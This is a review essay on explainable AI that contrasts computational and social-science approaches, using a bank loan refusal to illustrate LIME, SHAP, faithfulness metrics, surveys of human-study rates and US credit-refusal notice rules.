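# The gap between computer-science and social-science approaches to explainable AI, and whether it can be closed

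## What are the computational and the social-science approaches?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the outputs or workings of AI systems understandable to people. Broniatowski's (2021) report for the US standards agency NIST, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces interest in the subject to the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that followed rules supplied by specialists. That interest revived with machine learning, because a trained neural network contains no such rules to read, and because banks, hospitals and courts now use these networks in decisions about people.

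Research on XAI takes two main approaches. In the computational approach, researchers build explanation methods and judge them by calculations on the model, without human participants. In the social-science approach (a loose label), they start from psychology, philosophy or decision theory and judge an explanation by what it does for the person who receives it. Some papers use elements of both.

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will default on a loan, and refuses anyone above 40%. One applicant has a low income, a lot of debt and several missed payments on earlier credit. The model estimates her chance of default at 65%, compared with 10% for the average applicant. The bank refuses her the loan, and somebody asks why.

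### Working from the model

Computer scientists treat this as a question about the model and usually answer it in one of three ways. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its influence on the output. Missed payments might get 30 points, debt 20 and income 5. A rationale picks out a subset of the input as the reason, here perhaps the missed payments and the debt. A counterfactual explanation describes a difference that would have changed the output, for example that she would have got the loan if she had not missed any payments.

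The researcher can test all of these on the model itself, without showing anything to an applicant or loan officer. To test the counterfactual, she deletes the missed payments from the application and runs the model again. To test the attribution or the rationale, she blanks out the features that supposedly matter most and sees whether the estimate falls. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls this check erasure.

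Two widely used methods for producing an attribution are LIME and SHAP. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains the model's output for a single case. The software makes many altered copies of the application, some with fewer missed payments, some with less debt, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a weighted sum of a few features to the results, making copies close to the real application count more than distant ones. The weights in that sum are the attribution. The bank's model may be complex overall, but LIME assumes that a linear model describes it well enough close to this one applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail if the model is strongly nonlinear even near the case. They also limit the number of features in the sum, since nobody can take in hundreds of weights.

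Such a list can reveal flaws that an accuracy figure does not. In one of their demonstrations, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" got 94% of held-out posts right. But LIME's explanation of one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no bearing on either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

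Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, produce the same kind of list with a different method, SHAP. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payout among the players who earned it. In the loan example, the payout is the 55-point difference between the average estimate of 10% and this applicant's 65%. SHAP starts with none of her features known, reveals them one at a time, and measures how much the expected estimate changes at each step. Suppose missed payments alone raise it by 20 points, debt alone raises it by 10, and the two together add another 20 because the model scores the combination as especially risky. Missed payments then get 20 points if they are revealed before debt and 40 if they are revealed after it, while debt gets 10 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second. SHAP averages over all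 possible orders, which gives missed payments 30 points and debt 20. Income adds 5 in any order, so the contributions account for the full difference (10 + 30 + 20 + 5 = 65).

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one attribution of this additive form meets three conditions. The total must match the model's output. An absent feature must get nothing. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its share must not shrink. LIME belongs to the same family. Its usual weighting of near and far copies is chosen by judgement, but with one particular weighting its regression returns the Shapley values. The proof does not specify how to treat a feature as "unknown", so practitioners must decide. Most models cannot run with blanks, so the software averages over values the feature might have taken, often assuming that features vary independently,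 which they rarely do in a credit file.

LIME and SHAP are post hoc methods, meaning that they explain a finished model from the outside. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read, so that it serves as its own explanation. For the loan, that might be a points table or a rule such as "refuse anyone who has missed three payments and owes more than half a year's income". Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a post hoc explanation is a second model that imitates the first. It cannot match the first everywhere, because if it did, the bank could use the second model alone. Her best-known comparison concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest from more than 130 factors. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest about as accurately.

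Organisations still often choose the opaque model. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, attribute this to better performance on the dataset at hand, less manual work and the availability of ready-made software. They add that making a model's inner workings fully visible does not guarantee that people will understand them. Our applicant, for example, might see every row of a sixty-row points table and still not understand it.

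### Starting from the person who asks

A psychologist asked to explain why a bank refused a loan would probably start with who wants to know. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) sorts the people with a stake in an AI system into five classes: users, such as loan officers; affected parties, such as loan applicants; developers; regulators; and "deployers", who decide to bring the system in. A loan officer needs to know when to trust the model and when to overrule it, while an applicant cares whether the bank treated her fairly. Developers look for faults, and regulators look for someone to hold accountable. Langer and colleagues found more than 100 publications that present XAI as the way to satisfy wishes like these, but most only assert that it does. In their account, an explanation can satisfy any of these wishes only by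 improving someone's understanding, so studies of XAI should measure understanding.

Different people also ask different questions. Liao and Varshney summarise earlier research that used interviews with 20 designers to collect more than 50 questions users ask AI systems, grouped into nine categories. Answering "Why this prediction?" requires something like an attribution, while "What would I have to change to get a different one?" requires a counterfactual. Users also ask about the training data and how often the model errs, which LIME and SHAP don't address.

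What the recipient already believes also matters. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) drew on a survey of over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and criticized most XAI research for relying on the researchers' own intuition of what a good explanation is. He found that people fit their explanations to what they think the other person believes. They pick one or two causes out of many, and they usually answer a question of the form "why this rather than that?". Our applicant knows that she missed payments. Telling her that this led to her rejection adds little if she already thinks so, but it corrects a mistake if she blames her income.

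The last thing to ask is what she will do with the answer. Broniatowski works through a close relative of the loan case, an applicant for a rented flat whom an algorithm recommends rejecting. One answer plugs her details into the model's equation and shows that the result falls below the threshold, which suits a developer who is hunting for errors. Another answer is that she has no rental history, and that is something she can set about changing. (He reserves "explanation" for the first and calls the second an "interpretation". Computer scientists mostly use the two words interchangeably.)

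Researchers in this tradition test an explanation by giving it to people and seeing what they can do afterwards. They might ask participants to predict the model's output for a new application, estimate how much a given feature matters, or draw how they think the system works. Simulatability is how well a person given explanations can predict the model's outputs.

This report groups philosophy and decision theory with psychology under "social science", although neither is a social science, because all three set standards that can't be derived from the model itself. Philosophers have views on what a statement must do to count as an explanation, and psychologists can find out what people take from it. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, offers a way to work out what a piece of information is worth to a loan officer whose bank loses money on every default and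 forgoes interest on every good borrower it turns away. These standards don't always agree. Broniatowski recalls an older distinction between judging a decision by whether it follows from accepted axioms and judging it by how it turns out. He notes that an experienced physician may treat a patient correctly while getting the probabilities wrong.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that her income is too low. She and most people who saw her file would find this easy to believe. The explanation has plausibility, which means that it is convincing whether or not it is true of the model. It lacks faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did. Income accounts for only 5 of the 55 points that separate her from the average applicant. A higher salary alone would have left her above the bank's limit, so she could find better-paid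 work and still be refused.

A faithful explanation can also be unconvincing. If the model also gave weight to the hour the application arrived, a faithful explanation would have to include that, and many recipients would think it was a misprint.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers often confuse the two properties, and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction. Lenders also have a legal reason to care about the difference. The US rules that Broniatowski quotes require a creditor to disclose the principal reasons for a denial and "accurately describe the factors actually considered". The letter about income names a factor that the model scored, but hardly a principal one.

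An explanation can match a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model works. Rudin makes this point about re-arrest predictions, and it also applies to loans. Even if the bank's model never receives a postcode, a simple imitation of it might reproduce nearly all its refusals from applicants' postcodes, because postcodes correlate with income and debt. The explanation "She was refused because of where she lives" would then fit the decisions but misdescribe how the model reached them.

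Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also deny that better human performance is evidence of faithfulness. To show why, they imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, though the highlighting reveals nothing about how the model works. Usefulness is therefore distinct from faithfulness. Plausibility is no substitute for usefulness either, since persuasion is only one of the uses of explanations that *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists. Others include learning, checking what someone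 else has understood and assigning blame.

Faithfulness remains hard to establish by computation. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions. The results can vary with the task and the model, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validation as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

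### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) propose a way to connect calculations on the model with studies of people. They observe that explanations are needed where nobody can write down everything the system should achieve. For instance, a bank may want a "fair" loan model but be unable to turn fairness into a complete formula. Doshi-Velez and Kim then divide the ways of evaluating an explanation into three levels.

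| Level | Who takes part | What it might look like for the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users on the real task | Loan officers decide applications with and without the explanation |
| Human-grounded | People on a simplified task | Volunteers read invented applications and predict the model's answer |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program counts the rules in the explanation |

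The top level gives the strongest evidence but is the most expensive to run. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to compare results there against a demanding baseline, how much human-written explanations help other people with the same task. For the middle level, they suggest several tests, in which participants choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. The first test comes close to measuring plausibility. The second has features of both approaches. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgments of quality, but they include this test among the ways to check an explanation against the model's decisions, presumably because participants predict an output rather than judge the explanation.

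The bottom level relies on proxies, such as a count of rules. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a proxy most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that it tracks something people need, though they also allow proxies for immature methods and where a human study would be unethical. A short rule list, for example, would earn its good score because earlier experiments had found that loan officers or volunteers cope better with short lists. To find out which proxies suit which applications, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, where each cell records how well people did at that task with that method. Statistical analysis of the table could then identify the factors that make tasks or methods alike. They expected the table to be expensive to build, since every cell needs a test in a real application.

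## How far apart are the two literatures, and how did they separate?

XAI researchers have run comparatively few experiments with people, but exactly how few is harder to establish than the published figures suggest. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, scored a workshop's reading list. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed papers from twelve large computer-science conferences. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a general database of publications and preprints. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer questions about papers from the three main machine-learning conferences.

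| Who counted | Papers | Where they came from | Papers with a human study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 17 | Workshop reading list, 2017 | 4 |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 | Twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | About 1 in 5 |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2023–2024 | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 | Scopus, about a decade | 128 (0.7%) |

The highest share is more than thirty times the lowest, mainly because the four groups looked in different places and counted in different ways.

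### How each group counted

The organisers of the 2017 workshop had asked people to send in relevant papers, which produced a list of 23. Miller and colleagues set aside a survey of psychological research and five papers that were not really about explanation. Of the 17 left, four reported experiments with people, ten did not, and three were surveys or position papers with nothing to test. Five cited research on how people explain things, but only one of those, a survey of case-based reasoning, made real use of it. Case-based reasoning is an older technique in which a program solves a problem by adapting the solution to a similar one.

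Miller and colleagues describe this as a light scan and offer it only as an illustration. Seventeen recommended papers can't establish a rate for a whole field. Suh and colleagues misreport the result, writing that none of the papers included any empirical testing. The original table shows four that did, including the paper that introduced LIME.

Nauta and colleagues searched conference titles for words such as "explain" and "interpret", checked the papers by hand, and kept the 312 that introduced a new explanation method. About one in five of these papers evaluated the method with users. That figure includes studies in which laypeople did a simplified task, so it doesn't show how many methods were tested on professionals such as loan officers or doctors. Nauta and colleagues also skipped appendices, so they would have missed any user study reported only there. None of the twelve conferences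 they searched specialises in human–computer interaction (HCI), the branch of computing that studies how people use technology.

Moshkovitz and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. According to its answers, 11% of the papers included a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and found three wrong (12%). An error rate that high could change the 11% figure substantially, and a sample of 25 is too small to show whether the errors fall on the user-study question. I would not read the drop from Nauta and colleagues' one in five to 11% as a trend, because they counted only new methods, at more conferences, in earlier years.

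The figure of 0.7% comes from the biggest search and is the least reliable. Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. They then searched those titles and abstracts for "human", "user" or a similar word followed closely by "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". They read the 253 papers that remained, discarded 16 as off topic and found human studies in 128 of the rest.

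The other 18,001 papers count as having no human study, although nobody checked them. The list of terms also omits "study", so an abstract that mentions "a user study with 200 participants", the usual wording, would not match unless it also contained one of the listed phrases. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%.

A review of healthcare studies alone gives some idea of how much Suh and colleagues missed. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) screened 8,226 titles and abstracts from five databases and kept 1,346 papers as possible user studies. It excluded 967 of these because they weren't about healthcare, and 82 of the rest met its criteria. That is nearly two-thirds of the number Suh and colleagues found across all fields. About 30% of the healthcare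 papers it examined closely qualified. If the same were true of the 967, the total would be around 370, or three times the count from Scopus. This is a rough guess, and 370 would still be only 2% of 18,254.

Not every paper needs a human evaluation, though. Some of the 18,254 papers use explanation methods to make scientific discoveries, and Suh and colleagues accept that specialists can check those discoveries directly. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research on the inner workings of models when its purpose is to understand deep learning. Miller and colleagues don't want an experiment with every paper either, and think proxies are reasonable for early-stage methods. The worrying papers are those that claim to help people but never check whether they do. Suh and colleagues found 109 papers whose abstracts matched their human-testing terms but which had no human evaluation. Some had trained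 a model on human data or compared its output with human labels, and others simply asserted that the method was explainable by design.

Some human studies also settle little. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. In many of the studies, researchers asked participants little more than whether an explanation seemed explainable or whether they preferred it to an obviously bad one, and these questions measure plausibility.

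On the other side of the gap, some researchers test explanations on people without a working AI system. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues closely examined 274 healthcare papers and rejected 19 because the AI was simulated, 12 because there was no AI, and another 39 because nobody had evaluated the explanation itself. An experiment with a simulated system may show how a doctor responds to a certain kind of explanation, but not whether any existing method would produce one.

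### Who cites whom

Counts of user studies measure only what researchers do. They might still read each other's work, and citations give some evidence of that.

*Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems* (Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2018) mapped 289 core papers on explanation using the 12,412 papers that cite them, placing two core papers close together if many later papers cite both. Research on interpretable machine learning lay far from the psychology of explanation and was poorly connected to the older work on expert systems. Researchers in interpretable machine learning mostly validated their methods on standard datasets, while researchers on intelligent interfaces strongly emphasized real users.

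The map also does not divide neatly into two camps. HCI research on interaction design was far from cognitive psychology, so researchers who test systems on users may know no more about theories of explanation than those who don't. Abdul and colleagues chose 104 of their candidate core papers from their own knowledge and drew the cluster boundaries by eye, though an algorithm produced largely similar groups. They did not analyse philosophy or the wider social sciences.

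Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, is more optimistic. He collected 5,199 XAI papers up to the end of 2022 and found that a growing share had authors from two or more fields. He assigned each author to the field in which most of their papers appear. Medical researchers who write about XAI cite computer scientists much more than computer scientists cite them, but computer scientists cite psychologists more than psychologists cite them.

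In philosophy, this borrowing is concentrated on a few works. Ten works receive 32% of citations from computer-science XAI papers to philosophy, and Peter Lipton's "Contrastive Explanation" alone receives 6.4%. In psychology, the top ten works receive under 7%. The field labels are also unreliable. Two of the ten "philosophy" works are books by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, and the "psychology" list includes two technical papers on attribution methods for neural networks. Jacovi warns that the data are noisy and that the collection leans towards computer science. His comparison of directions shows which field cites the other more, but not how often either does so.

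In *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, Cunningham and Greene (2024) started from Jacovi's collection and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They expanded the collection to 20,604 papers by adding those with citation links to at least two papers in it, then used an algorithm to group papers that cite one another heavily. They treated a group as foundational if it was long-lived and lay on many of the routes between other groups in 2000–2010. The foundational groups were in computer science, statistics and psychology. They then measured how many of the possible citations from recent groups to these foundational groups actually occur.

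They found limited transfer that varied by subject. Researchers in computer vision relied more on recently central topics than on the foundations. Work on discrimination and fairness drew on the foundations more than work on hate speech or gender bias did, although the three subjects are closely related.

Cunningham and Greene also predicted how often pairs of groups would cite each other, based on how similar their texts and other citations were, then picked out the pairs that fell furthest short. Papers on counterfactual explanation and computer vision cited each other less than predicted. The same was true of language processing and a group that included work on contrastive explanation (an answer to "why this rather than that?"), and of medical imaging and a group concerned with scientific explanation, mental models and understanding.

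Jacovi reports that the field is becoming more multidisciplinary, while Cunningham and Greene, using largely the same core papers, report that little outside research reaches it. I think both can be right, because mixed authorship need not involve psychologists. Jacovi singles out medicine as the non-computing field with exponential growth, and a paper by a radiologist and a programmer counts as multidisciplinary even if it uses no theory of explanation. Cunningham and Greene also group psychology with statistics and older computer science, so their result isn't specifically about social science.

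Citation counts may also miss ideas that researchers pick up second-hand. A computer scientist who learns about contrastive explanation from Miller's survey of the social sciences will probably cite Miller rather than the philosophers. Jacovi's database classifies that survey as computer science, and it is among the ten works that computer-science XAI papers cite most. A good deal of psychology may therefore reach computer scientists through this one survey.

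Citing such work does not necessarily change what researchers do. Suh and colleagues read 253 papers, eleven of which cited Miller and colleagues' 2017 appeal to test explanations on people. Six of the eleven ran such tests, about the same proportion as among the other papers, though eleven is a very small sample.

### From expert systems to deep learning

Explanation was once an ordinary part of building an AI system. In the late 1970s and 1980s, the designers of expert systems, especially medical ones, built them to explain their advice. As interest moved to other kinds of AI, so did research on explanation. Abdul and colleagues trace this research through probabilistic networks, case-based reasoning and neural networks, from which researchers in the 1990s tried to extract readable rules.

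Another line of work began in the mid-1990s, as computers reached the general public and designers needed people to trust software that recommended films or managed their tasks, and later sensors that guessed what they were doing at home. HCI researchers argued that such a system should show users what information it had, how it had arrived at that information and what it was doing in response. They borrowed the idea of letting users ask "why?" from debugging tools. Because their aim was to help users, they routinely tested their work with them.

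The two lines had not fully separated by the mid-2000s. On the citation map, early methods for explaining machine-learned classifiers sit nearer to expert systems than to the interpretable machine learning that followed. Then deep learning made great progress on images and language, and a new group of researchers set out to explain its models. Abdul and colleagues offer three possible reasons for this group's weak links to earlier research: the old techniques were obsolete, the problems were different, or the newcomers neglected the earlier work. Their citation map is not enough to tell which of these reasons are right.

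Some older work also made little use of social science. Miller and colleagues gave a 1991 paper on explainable expert systems zero both for using social science and for testing on people. Their reading list also included a 2004 paper on an AI system for small-unit military tactics, which Nauta and colleagues credit with coining the term "XAI". It cited none of the social-science research that Miller and colleagues were looking for, but it did report a human study.

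The term caught on about twelve years later. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, analysed more than 16,000 publications for the French data-protection authority. They found that "explainability" and related words spread suddenly from 2016 and gradually displaced "interpretability". They link this to the Explainable AI programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which they date to 2015. In this account, XAI began partly as an engineering problem set by a funder. DARPA wanted soldiers and other operators to understand and trust deep-learning systems without a loss of performance.

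The timing is consistent with DARPA having had an influence, but the vocabulary alone isn't enough to isolate its contribution, because much else happened at the same time. LIME appeared in 2016, machine-learning conferences were starting workshops on interpretability, and by 2017 researchers were citing new European data-protection law as a reason for their work.

DARPA's 2016 call for proposals asked for evaluation with humans in the loop, which Miller and colleagues welcomed, and DARPA funded a team of psychologists alongside the technical teams. It is therefore hard to blame the low share of user studies at machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 on a lack of interest from DARPA.

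### Why the split has lasted

The usual explanation for the shortage of human studies is that they are expensive and slow. A researcher can test faithfulness overnight on a computer, while an experiment with people requires recruiting participants, paying them and often getting ethical approval. Small changes to a method's settings can also produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could rate. Yet Moshkovitz and colleagues offer cost and delay only as an anecdotal reason for the shortage. Some indirect evidence supports this reason, since Suh and colleagues found that many of the human studies relied on college students and that a number involved only two or three experts.

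But HCI researchers face the same costs and run more of these studies. Doctors are among the most expensive participants to recruit, yet Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found 82 studies in healthcare. Cost probably deters researchers most where they can publish without running such studies.

Many computer scientists also object to user studies on principle. Among the objections Nauta and colleagues collect is that people prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, so a user study may penalise a method for accurately reporting a model's strange behaviour. Another is that when an explanation looks wrong, the participant can't tell whether the method has failed or the model has learned something silly. Adebayo and colleagues found that some heatmaps meant to explain an image classifier closely resembled the output of a program that merely finds edges. The maps looked sensible because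 they outlined the object, so a person judging by eye could easily have approved them.

Suh and colleagues apply the opposite standard. They compare an untested explanation to a drug released without clinical trials, however good the theory behind it. They see an explanation as a message and argue that only the person who receives it can confirm that they have understood it.

This disagreement is well documented and fits the 56% of recent papers that claim to test faithfulness, but it can't account for everything. One in three of the papers in Nauta and colleagues' review offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. These researchers relied on their own judgement of plausibility, which both sides consider inadequate, instead of running a proper calculation or asking users.

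Another possible cause is benchmark culture, the habit of measuring progress by scores on shared datasets. Abdul and colleagues observed that interpretable machine learning was mostly tested on such datasets. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that benchmarks worked for deep learning because better methods made better predictions, whereas XAI has no equally clear signal of progress. Even so, 77% of the papers they analysed proposed a new method.

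Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used XAI methods. About half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and nearly as many because it was popular. Only 29% mentioned rigorous research behind it. The sample is small and probably over-represents enthusiasts, but it suggests that people may adopt a method even if no one has shown that it helps them.

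Berkouk and colleagues found that nearly 60 of the 100 most-cited XAI authors had published nothing on deep learning before they took up XAI. This counts against explaining the separation simply by habits carried over from deep learning. Most of the nearly 60 came from elsewhere in computer science or from fields such as medicine. They may have brought a preference for benchmarks from those fields, but none of these studies measured this.

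In 2016 and 2017, researchers discussed explainable AI at workshops attached to machine-learning conferences and, separately, at workshops attached to human-computer interaction (HCI) conferences. Jacovi remarks that the communities seldom share venues, and the citation map also indicates that they developed separately. It is unclear whether the separate venues keep researchers apart or only reflect an existing separation. Suh and colleagues leave open whether papers with human studies cluster at conferences such as CHI, the main HCI conference, rather than NeurIPS. Sorting their 128 papers by venue would be a first step toward an answer.

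Berkouk and colleagues propose a different kind of cause, that XAI serves as a buffer between AI developers and their critics. Regulators, users and journalists demand explanations, and XAI researchers respond with methods while the developers continue their work. As evidence, they report that only one of the 100 most-cited AI researchers helped write any of the 100 most-cited XAI publications. They also found that XAI has proportionally at least five times as many literature reviews as comparable areas of computer science. They interpret these reviews as guides for outsiders who want to know what methods are available.

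They present this as a hypothesis, and it is incomplete. If users' trust is one of the things outsiders demand, one might expect more experiments with users. The hypothesis is more plausible if those outsiders are satisfied once an explanation method exists and don't ask whether anyone understands its output.

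## What do computational measures of an explanation measure?

Researchers can score an explanation's faithfulness by running the model on altered inputs, as in the erasure test, so they don't need to test the explanation on people. There are many such scores, and the choice of score can determine which of two explanations counts as more faithful.

### Four formulas

Write s(x) for the model's score on the applicant's real data x, where a higher score means stronger support for refusing the loan. Two common measures apply to a rationale R, the set of features named as the reason. DeYoung and colleagues devised them for text, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write them in this form:

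sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Sufficiency measures how far the model's score for its output falls when the program removes everything except the rationale from the input. Low values are better, because they mean the model can produce the output from the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the program removes only the rationale. High values are better, because they mean the model needs the rationale to produce the output.

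The other two measures apply to an attribution φ, which gives each feature j a number φⱼ.

infidelity(φ) = average over perturbations I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

A perturbation I is a list of amounts to subtract from the features. The attribution predicts that the score will fall by φ·I, which is the sum of each amount multiplied by that feature's attribution. The term in square brackets is the actual fall. Lower infidelity is better because it means the attribution predicts changes in the score more accurately.

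faithfulness correlation(φ) = correlation, over random feature sets S of a fixed size, between s(x) − s(x with S removed) and the sum of φⱼ for the features in S

The correlation is higher when removing sets of features with larger total attributions causes larger falls in the model's output. Doubling every number in the attribution leaves the correlation unchanged but usually changes the infidelity.

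All four formulas let the researcher decide how to alter the input, and the scores depend on that choice. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) uses 50 random perturbations of a fifth of a standard deviation for infidelity. For faithfulness correlation, it uses 50 random subsets covering 30% of the features, which it replaces with their training averages.

Papers often report stability and complexity alongside faithfulness. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Complexity is how widely an attribution spreads its weight, and researchers usually prefer it to be low. Neither measures whether an explanation is true. For example, a program that gave missed payments as the reason for every credit refusal, without using the model at all, would be perfectly stable and have the lowest possible complexity.

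### One refusal, two verdicts

A small version of the loan case, with new numbers, shows how the measures can conflict. The applicant has missed payments (A), high debt (B) and a low income (C). To remove a feature, the program replaces its value with that of a typical approved applicant.

| Features kept | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal score | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

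Suppose the bank will name only one reason. Naming missed payments gives a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Naming debt gives a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Missed payments are the better explanation by sufficiency, where lower scores are better, but debt is the better one by comprehensiveness, where higher scores are better.

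Both calculations are correct. Missed payments do a lot of damage alone. Debt does little by itself, but debt and a low income together do even more damage than missed payments, so removing the missed payments hardly helps her.

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the program can reveal the features. Missed payments add 0.5 in the two of six orders where they come first, 0.5 when they come second after debt, 0.4 when they come second after income, and 0.1 in the two orders where they come last. The average is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 6 = 0.35. The same procedure gives debt 0.25 and income 0.20, and the three values add up to the full difference of 0.8.

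Missed payments therefore have the highest Shapley value. But if the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.65, debt is the only feature whose removal would get her the loan. The value for missed payments is high largely because it includes situations where her debt or her low income is absent, although she has both.

The same measure can rate these Shapley values as poor or good, depending on how many features the program removes at a time. When it removes one, the score falls by 0.1 for missed payments, 0.3 for debt and 0.2 for income, and the faithfulness correlation is −0.65. When it removes two, the correlation is +0.94. Three comparisons are far too few for a stable correlation, but infidelity, where lower is better, shows a similar reversal. An attribution that lists the three single-feature falls has zero infidelity when the program removes one feature at a time, compared with 0.02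 for the Shapley values. When the program removes two at a time, the Shapley values score better, at about 0.02 compared with about 0.10 for the list.

### What "faithful" leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues construct a similar example with four features, in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each prefer a different explanation of the same output. They then show that all these measures have a common structure, which they call the faithfulness functional:

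Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜 over ω ~ ν of ℓ(ω; s)

Here e is the explanation. The distribution ν determines which comparisons ω the program makes between the real input and altered ones. The rule ℓ determines what counts as a good response from the model, and 𝒜 combines the results into one number. A researcher has to choose ν, ℓ and 𝒜 to get a score.

| Measure | Comparisons | Good response | Combination |
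|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | One input, with only the rationale kept | The score stays high | None needed |
| Comprehensiveness | One input, with the rationale removed | The score falls | None needed |
| Infidelity | Many perturbed inputs | The score changes as predicted | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random feature sets of one size removed | Larger totals go with larger falls | Correlation |

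Eight published measures fit this form without any change in how they rank explanations. None of the three choices follows from the requirement that an explanation be "faithful".

Shanklin and colleagues argue that measures of faithfulness disagree mainly because faithfulness is a single requirement that is incomplete until somebody says what the explanation claims. They consider this a bigger cause than rival ideas of what faithfulness is, or different errors in estimating one agreed quantity. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and "missed payments" could mean that these were enough for a refusal or that the score would have been much lower without them. In the loan example, the first claim is roughly right and the second is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg had already called the requirement vague and incomplete, and proposed completing it with whatever people take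 the explanation to mean.

The argument against rival ideas is weaker than it looks, because the functional covers only measures that compare the model's outputs on different inputs. It excludes the rival idea, held by some researchers, that an explanation is faithful only if it matches the computation inside the model. It also excludes tests that retrain the model without the supposedly important features. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales, and it holds up well within those limits.

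### Notices of credit refusal

How an explanation will be used might settle any choices that the word "faithful" leaves open. Shanklin and colleagues apply this idea to the notices in which US lenders must tell people the principal reasons for refusing them credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, impose this duty, and the official interpretation adds that lenders may not leave out any principal reason. The federal consumer-finance regulator said in 2022 that the duty applied in full to lenders using complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the statute and the official interpretation remain in force.

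Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons to list in a notice. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for a notice of fixed length, this selects the notice that scores highest on a variant of faithfulness correlation. The procedure therefore contains an implicit measure of faithfulness, and Shanklin and colleagues can check the choices built into that measure against the law.

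They find good support for choosing a reference profile close to the borderline for approval. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving her, and one purpose of the law is to show applicants where they fell short. The legal text supports this choice less firmly than the law's purposes do, because one of the two example methods in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, while the other compares her with all applicants. The procedure permits a borderline reference, though Wells Fargo's illustration used a much more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every predictor.

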